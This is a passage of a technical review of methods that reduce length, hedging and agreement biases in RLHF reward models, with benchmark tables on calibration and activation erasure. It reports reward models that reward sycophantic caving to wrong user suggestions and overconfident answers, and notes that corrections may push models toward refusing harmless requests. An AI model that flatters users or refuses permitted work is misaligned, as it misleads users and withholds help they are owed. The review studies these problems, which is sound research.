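*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this problem with a newer approach, creating pairs in which length and content vary separately. Some answers are rewritten to be longer or shorter with the same meaning, and others are written at the same length with worse content. If changing only the length reverses the reward model's choice in more than half of the rewrites, Kim, Oh and Lee treat the original choice as biased and train the model on the reversed one. They report less length bias and policies that write more concisely. The approach depends on being able to shorten an answer without changing its content, which is harder for a proof than for an answer with filler.

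### Balancing data that include refusals

The experiments above used helpfulness data, which tends to favor longer answers, but safety data can favor shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on preferences for harmlessness and found that its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3. Reinforcement learning with this model did not make answers longer. The researchers were not surprised, because short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless.

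Many developers train one reward model on both kinds of data, and balancing the combined set could then make the model more inclined to refuse. Consider an invented dataset of 1,200 pairs that all fall into the same bin of length differences:

| Pairs | Longer answer won, before | Shorter answer won, before | Longer answer won, after | Shorter answer won, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 720 | 280 | 360 | 280 |
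| Safety | 80 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Balancing drops half of the pairs in which the longer answer won. Longer and shorter answers now win equally often across the whole dataset, but among the safety pairs, the shorter answer now wins 75% of the time, up from 60%. The discarded safety pairs would include many in which a helpful answer to a harmless request beat a refusal. *Patterning in Practice* gave less weight to pairs like these, and accuracy on harmless requests fell sharply.

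Balancing the safety pairs separately would have a different drawback, because it would drop 40 of the 120 pairs in which the shorter answer won. In many of those 40, the shorter answer would be a correct refusal of a dangerous request. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues measured how balancing affects refusals, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### Recent reward models that penalise length

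Fein and colleagues found that several strong reward models now penalise length in padded maths solutions, whatever their developers did about length. For the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each grade-school maths problem in GSM8K 100 times. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length to each problem, then had the same model rewrite the correct one to be at least two to three times longer, with more explanation and the same final answer.

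The table shows how often each unmodified reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

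DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its score of 83.7% on verbose solutions mostly reflects a bias towards long text. The four newer models were much better at the maths but did worse when the correct solution was longer, with AllenAI-Llama-8B losing most of its advantage over guessing.

### Did data curation cause the reversal?

Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' behaviour to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but they did not compare any of the models with a version trained on uncurated data. DeBERTa can't serve as that comparison because it also differs from the others in architecture and age.

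The developers' accounts give only limited support. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe reducing 40 million preference pairs to the 26 million used for the three Skywork models. People checked a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled further pairs using these as a guide, and reward models helped to filter the rest. The aim was to keep correctly labelled pairs, and the main description includes no step that balances length. Malik and colleagues, who built AllenAI-Llama-8B, trained their reward models on two existing preference collections, separately and combined. They discuss the choice of data, base model and training settings, but not length balancing.

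Correcting labels could still weaken a preference for length if annotators had often chosen long answers that were wrong, but it is less clear why it would create a preference for short ones. The Skywork models don't always prefer short answers. On RM-Bench, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored 91.9% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 70.1% when the wrong answer did, so it tends to favour elaborate answers. Fein and colleagues themselves found that Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27. The penalty on length may be limited to certain kinds of text, such as padded maths solutions.

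Other explanations also fit the results. The three Skywork models share a training procedure but lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points, which suggests that the base model matters. Malik and colleagues also found that the base model had a large effect on maths scores. Benchmarks may have played a part too. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the better answer is about as long as the worse one or shorter, and developers who used it to choose between models would have had no reason to keep one that favoured longer answers.

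The verbose solutions could also be worse than the originals in ways unrelated to length. A fairly small language model wrote them, and it may have introduced mistakes along with the extra explanation.

A direct test would be to train the same base model once on curated pairs and once on uncurated pairs, then have both versions score the GSM8K solutions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork have already trained reward models on both kinds of data, but they report only the models' average benchmark scores.

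### Consequences for judging long reasoning

Whatever the cause, the GSM8K results show a risk in using these models to select solutions to maths problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B would score a shorter wrong solution above a padded correct one about 44% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the same tendency could make a policy less likely to write out its working.

Fein and colleagues lengthened solutions that were already complete, so the extra words were mostly unnecessary. The results therefore don't show how the models score reasoning that needs to be long. A reward model might penalise repetition and still give full credit for additional steps in a harder problem.

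The experiment also lacked a long incorrect solution, which makes the falls in accuracy harder to interpret. The models might penalise length, or they might be worse at detecting mistakes in long text. When the incorrect solution is the long one, accuracy should rise if the models penalise length and fall if they miss more mistakes in long text. Erasing a length direction inside the models recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer ones, which gives some support to the idea that they penalise length.

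Training on longer examples may not help a reward model judge long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided training answers into four groups by length, trained reward models on each group and tested them on long answers. The accuracy of models that output a score hardly varied with the length of the training answers, but models that write out their judgments as text tended to do better after training on longer answers.

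## Subtracting the effect of length from finished scores

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which deducts a fixed amount for every character. The right amount is hard to choose because reward models use different scales. A common setting of 0.001 points per character takes 1 point from an answer of 1,000 characters. This deduction would outweigh the differences between answers if a model's scores vary by tenths of a point, but would hardly matter if they vary by tens of points.

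Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, avoid this problem by estimating the deduction from the scores themselves.

### How the calibration works

The method needs a collection of answers that the reward model has already scored. It first fits a smooth curve that gives the typical score at each length. To find the height of the curve at 1,000 characters, it takes the answers closest to that length, usually a third of the collection, and fits a straight line through them, with more weight on the nearest ones. The line's value at 1,000 characters becomes the height of the curve there. After doing this for every length, the method repeats the fit a few times with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the curve, so that unusual scores can't distort it. The last step is to subtract the curve:

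$$\text{calibrated score} = \text{score} - \text{curve}(\text{length})$$

Suppose a reward model's curve is 1.0 at 500 characters, 2.0 at 1,000 and 2.5 at 2,000. The table shows what happens to three answers to the same prompt. The last column applies the fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character instead.

| Answer | Characters | Score | Curve | Calibrated score | Score with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
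| A | 500 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| B | 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 2,000 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The reward model originally ranks C first and A last. Calibration puts A first because A exceeds the typical score for its length by the most. The fixed penalty also puts A first but moves C to last, because it keeps deducting at the same rate even at lengths where the curve has begun to flatten.

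The curve shows how the average score changes with length, but not why. Huang and colleagues treat the whole change as bias, which is correct only if answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Suppose that answers of 2,000 characters really are 0.4 points better than answers of 1,000. Then most of the curve's 0.5-point rise reflects better quality, and C should lose 2.1 points rather than 2.5. Its calibrated score would be 1.3, enough to put it first. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for some prompts, such as requests for brevity.

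### Results on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues calibrated 33 reward models on RewardBench, fitting one curve per model to all 5,970 answers in the benchmark. The models gained 2.93 points on average, or 3.11 when a length penalty was added. Five models lost accuracy after calibration alone, but none lost much more than 1 point.

The RewardBench score averages four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Huang and colleagues analyse Chat Hard separately but give no such results for the other three, so the effect on safety and reasoning is unknown. A 14.7-point gain on Chat Hard and a 1-point loss in each of the other categories would produce the same average.

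Chat Hard probably accounts for much of the gain. The shorter answer is right about 90% of the time in that category, and the models most biased toward long answers improved most on it. The shorter answer is also right 60% of the time across RewardBench as a whole, so the assumption behind the method is false there. Subtracting 1.4 times the curve worked best, although it leaves the reward model biased toward short answers.

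Refusals are usually short, so in Safety, subtracting a curve that rises with length should favour them whether or not the request is harmful. If this corrected the model's choice on 10% of the 490 prompts where refusing is right and made it wrong on 10% of the 250 where refusing is wrong, Safety accuracy would rise by 3.2 points, even though the model had become more likely to prefer refusals of harmless requests. The side effect could therefore go unnoticed even when Safety is scored separately.

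In Reasoning, calibration could remove credit for length that had helped a reward model recognise complete solutions. The average score could hide that loss on a benchmark where the shorter answer is right more often than the longer one.

Huang and colleagues also calibrated for formatting alone, measured by counting headers, lists and bold text, which raised the average score by 1.86 points. Calibrating for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58 points, less than calibrating for length alone. They suggest that the two features may overlap, which their method does not take into account.

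### When the longer answer is the better one

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, by Shinoda and colleagues, compares the length penalty and the calibration with its own method, which edits individual neurons. The tests used two reward models, FsfairX and a small version of GRM. The first two columns of results divide RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter. The remaining columns come from RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones.

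| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, calibrated | 90.6% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
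| FsfairX, calibrated | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

On RewardBench, both corrections made FsfairX about 1.7 points less accurate where the better answer was longer and 7 to 8 points more accurate where it was shorter. The gain outweighs the loss even when both kinds of pair count equally, since the simple average of the two accuracies rises by about 3 points after calibration. GRM started with almost no length preference. The length penalty made it slightly favor short answers, while calibration moved it slightly toward long ones.

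The trade-off was much worse on RM-Bench. Calibration lowered FsfairX's accuracy on easy pairs by nearly 29 points and raised it on hard pairs by about 30. The model went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones, and its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. GRM's overall accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.9 points. Both models also became slightly less accurate on normal pairs, where the two answers have the same style.

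### Why a pooled correlation can mislead

Developers often check a length correction by calculating the pooled correlation, which is the correlation between score and length over all answers to all prompts. Huang and colleagues found that calibration reduced its average size on RewardBench from 0.293 to 0.023. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant measure is the within-prompt correlation, which is calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged.

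A curve of score against length fitted to answers from many prompts can differ from the relationship among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts attract longer answers than others, and a reward model may score all answers to one prompt higher than all answers to another. These differences between prompts affect the fitted curve, but they have no effect on which answer to a prompt wins, and preference training does not control them.

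Suppose a reward model scores four answers to each of two prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, it adds only 0.1 points per 100 tokens. The answers to the second prompt are longer, and they all happen to get higher scores. For simplicity, the calibration in this example fits a straight line.

| Prompt | Tokens | Scores of two answers | Scores after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 0.45 and 1.45 | 0.05 and 1.05 |
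| Simple question | 300 | 0.65 and 1.65 | −0.55 and 0.45 |
| Request for detail | 500 | 2.35 and 3.35 | 0.35 and 1.35 |
| Request for detail | 700 | 2.55 and 3.55 | −0.25 and 0.75 |

The best-fit line through all eight points rises by 0.4 points per 100 tokens because it combines the small effect of length with the large difference between the prompts. Subtracting it reduces the pooled correlation from 0.83 to exactly zero. Within each prompt, however, scores now fall by 0.3 points per 100 tokens, and the correlation drops from 0.20 to −0.51. As a result, best-of-four selection picks a shorter answer to each prompt than it would have before the calibration.

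If the prompts with longer answers instead have lower scores, the fitted line may slope downwards. Subtracting it then raises the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones, even if the reward model was neutral about length within each prompt.

### The test with 64 answers per prompt

Lamparth and colleagues report a test of the calibration under best-of-64 selection, and Fein and colleagues, an overlapping team, report the same results. The calibration did worse than the teams' own method, which erases a length direction. This is one experiment by researchers with a rival method, though its design is straightforward.

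Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The researchers fitted the curves on some of the prompts and tested them on 512 others from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K. Across five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037, as the calibration's designers intended. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K.

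| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy of selected answers, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 to 0.048 | 0.297 to 0.015 | 32.8% to 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 to −0.099 | 0.030 to 0.146 | 71.5% to 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 to −0.065 | 0.022 to 0.112 | 68.3% to 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 to −0.138 | −0.005 to 0.134 | 71.9% to 71.3% |
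| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 to −0.228 | −0.024 to 0.074 | 65.8% to 66.2% |

The averages understate how much the newer models worsened, because DeBERTa, which strongly preferred length, improved on both sets of prompts. For the other four models, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval. On the maths problems in GSM8K, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12, so the calibration introduced a length preference within prompts where there had been almost none.

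The new preference favoured short answers on AlpacaEval and long ones on GSM8K. The difference probably arises because harder maths problems lead to longer solutions, which tend to get lower scores. The fitted curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would reward long solutions. The researchers do not report the pooled correlation on GSM8K, which would help confirm this.

Calibration mostly did little damage to the selected answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points on GSM8K, or about 29 of the 807 problems, but no other model lost more than 0.6. Skywork-Qwen-8B acquired nearly as strong a preference for length as AllenAI-Llama-8B but lost far less accuracy, so the strength of that preference alone doesn't predict the loss. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the answers selected with and without calibration, with an adjustment for length. The calibrated scores did slightly better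 for two reward models, slightly worse for two and about the same for one, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%.

### Policies trained on calibrated scores

Stronger evidence for Huang and colleagues' method comes from trained policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers. They used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without reinforcement learning. They did this with two language models and two reward models, and calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 6.8 to 9.6 points in all four combinations. This measure estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer the policy's answers to those of a reference model if both were equally long.

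Training on the original scores also lowered the policies' average results on eight general benchmarks, including GSM8K, and calibration made these drops smaller. This is mildly reassuring about reasoning, but Huang and colleagues discuss only the average, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a policy refuses dangerous requests.

Shinoda and colleagues repeated the experiment with FsfairX and the small version of GRM. The length-controlled win rate again rose in all four combinations, though by only 1.2 to 5.3 points. The win rate without length adjustment fell in three of the four, by up to 7.2 points. Ratings on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, also fell in three, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Both declines might be due to judges favouring long answers or to the loss of useful detail.

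The policy results and the best-of-64 results are compatible. DPO on the original scores made Huang and colleagues' policies considerably more verbose, so those scores did contain a length preference to remove. With FsfairX, for example, the average answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters after training on the original scores, but shrank to 1,867 with calibrated scores. The newer reward models in the best-of-64 test had much less length bias within prompts. Huang and colleagues found that calibration reverses few choices when a model's length preference is weak, but they measured that preference by the pooled correlation, which can be strong even when the within-prompt correlation is close to zero.

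### Adjusting the correction

The calibration also has an adjustable strength, γ, which multiplies the curve before subtraction. Lamparth and colleagues kept γ at 1 for every reward model because that value removes the pooled correlation. A developer could reasonably object that they tested the method without tuning its main parameter for each model.

Tuning γ would probably have helped some of the models. In the two-prompt example, a γ of 0.25 would subtract 0.1 points per 100 tokens and remove the within-prompt effect exactly. Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation on AlpacaEval was 0.065 without calibration and −0.138 with it, so a straight line between these values crosses zero at a γ of about 0.3. The same rough method gives a γ of about 0.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval, but any positive γ would worsen that model's correlation on GSM8K. Calibration moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation further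 from zero on both sets of prompts, so no positive γ would have helped it.

Estimating the effect of length within prompts would be a more direct remedy. Huang and colleagues did this when they calibrated GPT-4 as a judge of pairs of answers. They fitted the strength of its preference against the difference in length between two answers to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts cancelled out. In the two-prompt example, this method would give the correct slope of 0.1. The best-of-64 test did not include a within-prompt version. This method would still remove deserved credit wherever the longer answer to a prompt tends to be better, because the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish that credit from bias.

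## Erasing length, hedging and agreement inside the model

A reward model's activations hold more information than the score computed from them, so several teams edit the activations instead of the score. Fein and colleagues use the projection explained earlier to erase one direction in the activations for each bias, and they report in detail how this changes the model's other judgments.

### Finding a direction for each bias

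The method starts from pairs of answers that differ in one feature. The direction to erase is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of each answer. Finding it takes about 500 examples for most datasets and doesn't require retraining.

| Bias | Answer with the feature | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padded correct maths solution | Concise correct solution to the same problem |
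| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" | "The answer is…", with the same answer |
| Agreement | Repeats the answer that the user suggested | Gives a different answer |

The length and hedging pairs hold correctness fixed, but the agreement pairs can't, because agreeing with a suggestion and disagreeing with it mean giving different answers. If the suggestions in the examples are wrong more often than right, the agreement direction will partly represent being wrong.

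### Erasing length

The first test used the GSM8K pairs described earlier, each with a wrong solution and a correct one that is either concise or padded. The table shows how often the reward model scored the correct solution higher, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 75.5% |
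| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% to 84.5% | 71.0% to 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% to 78.9% | 67.5% to 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% to 75.3% | 67.7% to 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% to 45.8% | 83.7% to 46.6% |

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edit recovered most of the accuracy lost to padding without harming the model's judgments of concise solutions. The two Skywork-Qwen models also improved clearly, but the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

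Removing the length direction cut DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions by 37 points, from 83.7%. The original accuracy came mostly from choosing the longer solution, which was always the correct one in these pairs. Without the length direction, DeBERTa guesses on both kinds of pair, so the edit removed a shortcut from a model that already could not judge the maths.

A direction learned from padded maths solutions may have a different effect on other text. On RewardBench 2, the edit cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07. In the four newer models, the correlation was already positive and the edit raised it slightly, most for AllenAI-Llama-8B (from 0.37 to 0.44). Fein and colleagues expected a rise because they were removing a penalty on long answers. However, the edit may have corrected a penalty in maths by strengthening a preference for length elsewhere.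 The correlations are pooled, so they can't show whether that happened.

The best-of-64 test is more informative. It uses the same candidate answers as the test of Huang and colleagues' calibration. For the AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers built a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 other prompts. The length-adjusted win rate below compares the answers selected after the edit with those selected before it.

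| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Accuracy of selected answers, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 to 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% to 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 to 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% to 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 to 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% to 71.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 to 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% to 68.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 to −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% to 71.3% |

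AllenAI-Llama-8B is the exception. The edit nearly eliminated its mild preference for short answers, but the model then selected worse answers than before. A developer who checked only the correlation would have counted the edit as a success. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as either overcorrection or harmful substitution, but they can't say which because nobody measured the confidence or agreement of the selected answers.

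The loss may come from how the direction was built. The longest and shortest of 64 answers probably differ in completeness as well as length, so erasing the difference between them could remove useful information. Erasing length also lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 79.8% to 77.9%, a larger drop than in the other newer models.

On GSM8K, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models averaged 69.4% both before and after the erasure. Among solutions to the same problem, their scores barely correlated with length even before the erasure, although the same models penalised padded solutions. Language models apparently add little padding of that kind on their own, so the penalty does less harm in practice than the first test suggests.

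### Erasing hedging

The hedging edit had much larger effects. Fein and colleagues tested it on GSM8K-MC (a multiple-choice version of GSM8K), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). These are the results for Skywork-Llama-8B:

| How often the first answer scores higher | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
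|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong over blunt wrong | 0.7% to 60.2% | 2.4% to 47.1% | 8.3% to 76.0% | 10.0% to 55.7% |
| Hedged correct over blunt wrong | 26.5% to 68.1% | 46.3% to 73.0% | 66.8% to 81.1% | 43.0% to 66.5% |
| Direct correct over hedged correct, on questions the model gets right | 100% to 59.9% | 99.7% to 65.4% | 98.8% to 74.3% | 93.1% to 58.6% |
| Direct correct over hedged correct, on questions the model gets wrong | 100% to 50.8% | 98.6% to 33.7% | 87.2% to 23.1% | 91.4% to 47.3% |

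A reward model "gets a question right" here if it scores the correct answer highest when no answer contains a hedge.

The edit improved the results in the first two rows. Before it, the reward model almost never scored a wrong answer on GSM8K-MC higher for admitting doubt, and it usually scored a correct answer that began with a hedge below a wrong answer that didn't. A policy trained on either pattern would learn to sound certain regardless of the facts.

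The third row seems to show that the edit damaged the model. On maths questions it can answer, the edited model scores a needlessly hedged answer above a plain correct one about 40% of the time, though by the standard described earlier it should never do so.

But the original 100% was not evidence of good judgment, because the model penalised hedges everywhere and preferred the direct answer almost as often on questions it got wrong. A well-calibrated reward model would favour directness more on questions it can answer than on those it can't, so the gap between the last two rows matters more than either row alone. That gap grew from 12 points to 51 on PlausibleQA and from 1 to 32 on MMLU. The original model probably had some information about which questions it could answer, but its penalty on hedging was so large that it decided nearly every comparison.

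On the factual datasets, the edit mostly corrects the reward model's bias. On GSM8K-MC, the gap grew only from 0 to 9 points, and the model went from a strong bias to almost none. Reinforcement learning with the edited model would no longer train a policy to drop its hedges in maths, but it would do little to discourage needless ones.

The other four reward models show a similar pattern. After the edit, all of them still favoured direct correct answers on 56% to 77% of the questions they got right, depending on the model and dataset. The edit slightly overcorrected DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so that adding a hedge to the correct answer raised their average accuracy by 3.6 and 1.5 points, respectively.

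All these tests use one stock phrase. To check other wording, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty of each answer, from 1 to 10, in 257 cases where the edit changed a reward model's choice on RewardBench 2. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The direction therefore covers more than one phrase, but the ratings don't measure whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

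*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models prefer answers that keep necessary caveats. Attorneys drafted or revised legal answers, and a language model removed the caveats while keeping the length about the same. A 3-billion-parameter version of GRM preferred the answer with caveats only 21% of the time, and FsfairX did so 40% of the time. The researchers then found directions that separated misleading answers from good ones in cases where the reward model had chosen wrongly, and removed those directions from the weights of the final layer. GRM's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 89.5% on a group of tests covering missing caveats and excessive deference to the user. These tests include no answers with unnecessary caveats, so a model that rewarded every caveat could also score well.

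### Erasing stated confidence

A second honesty test uses stated confidence levels. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then calculated the correlation between the preferred level and whether the model got the question right. A higher correlation means that the model rewards confidence mainly on questions it gets right.

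The researchers found a direction in the model's activations for each of length, hedging and agreement, and erased all three at different strengths. A strength of 1 removes all of the activation along each direction, 0.5 removes half, and 1.5 subtracts more than was there, which reverses its sign.

| Reward model | Original | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
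| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete erasure doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than 60% for the two Llama-based models. These two had the highest correlations before erasure, so their preference for confident answers was partly justified, and erasing it removed useful information along with the bias. Half-strength erasure harmed none of the five models, but Skywork-Qwen-8B did better with complete erasure. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose the strength for each model.

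### Erasing agreement with the user

For agreement, the researchers repeated the test with wrong suggestions from the user and counted how often the reward model switched away from an answer it would otherwise have got right (caving). They also measured how often a right suggestion corrected an answer the model would otherwise have got wrong. The table gives the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

| Dataset | Caves to a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion |
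|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 75.6% to 88.7% | 96.3% to 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% to 36.2% | 82.6% to 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% to 23.2% | 70.1% to 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% to 52.4% | 78.0% to 19.6% |

On MMLU, the edit reduced caving by 14 points but also reduced acceptance of right suggestions by 45. On GSM8K-MC, caving rose and acceptance of right suggestions fell. Across the five reward models and four datasets, caving fell in 17 of 20 cases and acceptance of right suggestions fell in 18. Wherever both fell, acceptance fell by more. One of the better tradeoffs was for Skywork-Llama-8B on BigBench, where caving fell from 30.5% to 17.7% and acceptance of right suggestions fell from 35.9% to 16.0%.

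The edit did not simply make the models ignore the user's suggestions. A reward model that ignored them would score close to 0% in both columns, because it would keep the right answers in the first and the wrong ones in the second. But the edited AllenAI-Llama-8B still changed its choice on more than a third of the MMLU questions. The rise in caving on GSM8K-MC also suggests that the direction carried information about correctness.

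Fein and colleagues call this bias entangled because the models appear to represent deserved and undeserved agreement in much the same way. They tested this by training a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For hedged and direct answers, the AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00, and it fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 after they removed one direction from the activations.

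This comparison is uneven because the hedging classifier only had to detect whether an answer contained a hedge, whereas the agreement classifier had to detect whether the agreement was deserved. A fair comparison would test both on separating deserved from undeserved cases. The behavioural results support the distinction better. After the hedging edit, the reward models treated hedges differently depending on whether the models could answer the question, but the agreement edit mostly reduced deserved and undeserved agreement together.

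*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from trained policies. The method prepares edits to the reward model's final layer for seven features, including length, confidence, hedging and agreement. It limits the strength of each edit to keep the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a set amount, then applies the edits that seem most relevant to a given set of prompts. The researchers trained two small policies with the original and edited versions of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers.

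| Policy | Sycophancy before training | After training, original reward model | After training, edited reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Rated quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for the first policy and stayed at about 4.0 for the second. The edited reward model therefore reduced flattery and undue agreement without lowering rated quality. However, the method can combine several edits, so the agreement edit may not have caused this result. The ratings also don't show whether the policies still agreed with users who were right.

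### What stable overall accuracy can hide

Despite these large changes, Fein and colleagues found little effect on RewardBench 2. Mean accuracy across the five reward models was 70.1% before erasure and at least 69.3% after it, whether the researchers erased length, position, hedging or a combination. The largest drop, 0.8 points, was well within the 5-point loss they had decided to tolerate.

The results don't include a separate Safety score, and overall accuracy across six categories could hide a change in it. They therefore don't show whether erasing length changes how a reward model scores short refusals, or whether erasing hedging changes how it scores cautious ones.

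Erasing a bias can also change the size of the scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. For one Skywork model, erasing hedging cut the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. Almost all of the change came from the good answers, whose average score fell from 18.1 to 3.3. Unless the developer rescales the scores, reinforcement learning with this model would have a much weaker effect. The gap for AllenAI-Llama-8B grew slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0.

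Even erasing answer position reduced the Skywork model's gap to 11.9 points. An option's place in a list has no bearing on its quality, so erasing a direction that represented only position should not remove two fifths of the gap. The direction probably overlaps with something the model uses to identify good answers. On GSM8K-MC, the position edit reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.6.

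### Safety results from related edits

Sun and colleagues report Safety separately in their work on formatting bias. Suppressing formatting features with a sparse autoencoder lowered Safety accuracy on RM-Bench by an average of 0.8 points across six reward models. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activation difference between formatted and plain answers, cut one Skywork model's Safety accuracy from 96.5% to 50.1%, the level of guessing. Sun and colleagues attribute this drop to entangled representations.

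The collapse is only weak evidence against Fein and colleagues' method, which works differently. The simpler method subtracts the same vector from every answer's activations, formatted or not. Doing this just before the final layer would lower every score by the same amount, so the rankings would not change. But Sun and colleagues do it earlier in the network, so later layers may have received activations unlike any in training. That could ruin the model's judgments even if formatting and safety were unrelated.

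Liu, Bo and colleagues also separate requests that a model should refuse from those it should answer. They report results on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Should refuse | Should answer | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 89.0% to 96.0% | 51.2% to 61.6% | 54.3% to 57.7% |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 92.6% to 90.1% | 44.6% to 39.1% | 69.7% to 68.2% |
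| GRM (3B) | 97.3% to 97.9% | 86.0% to 82.8% | 36.2% to 28.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 97.5% to 98.9% | 79.2% to 82.6% | 62.5% to 62.8% |
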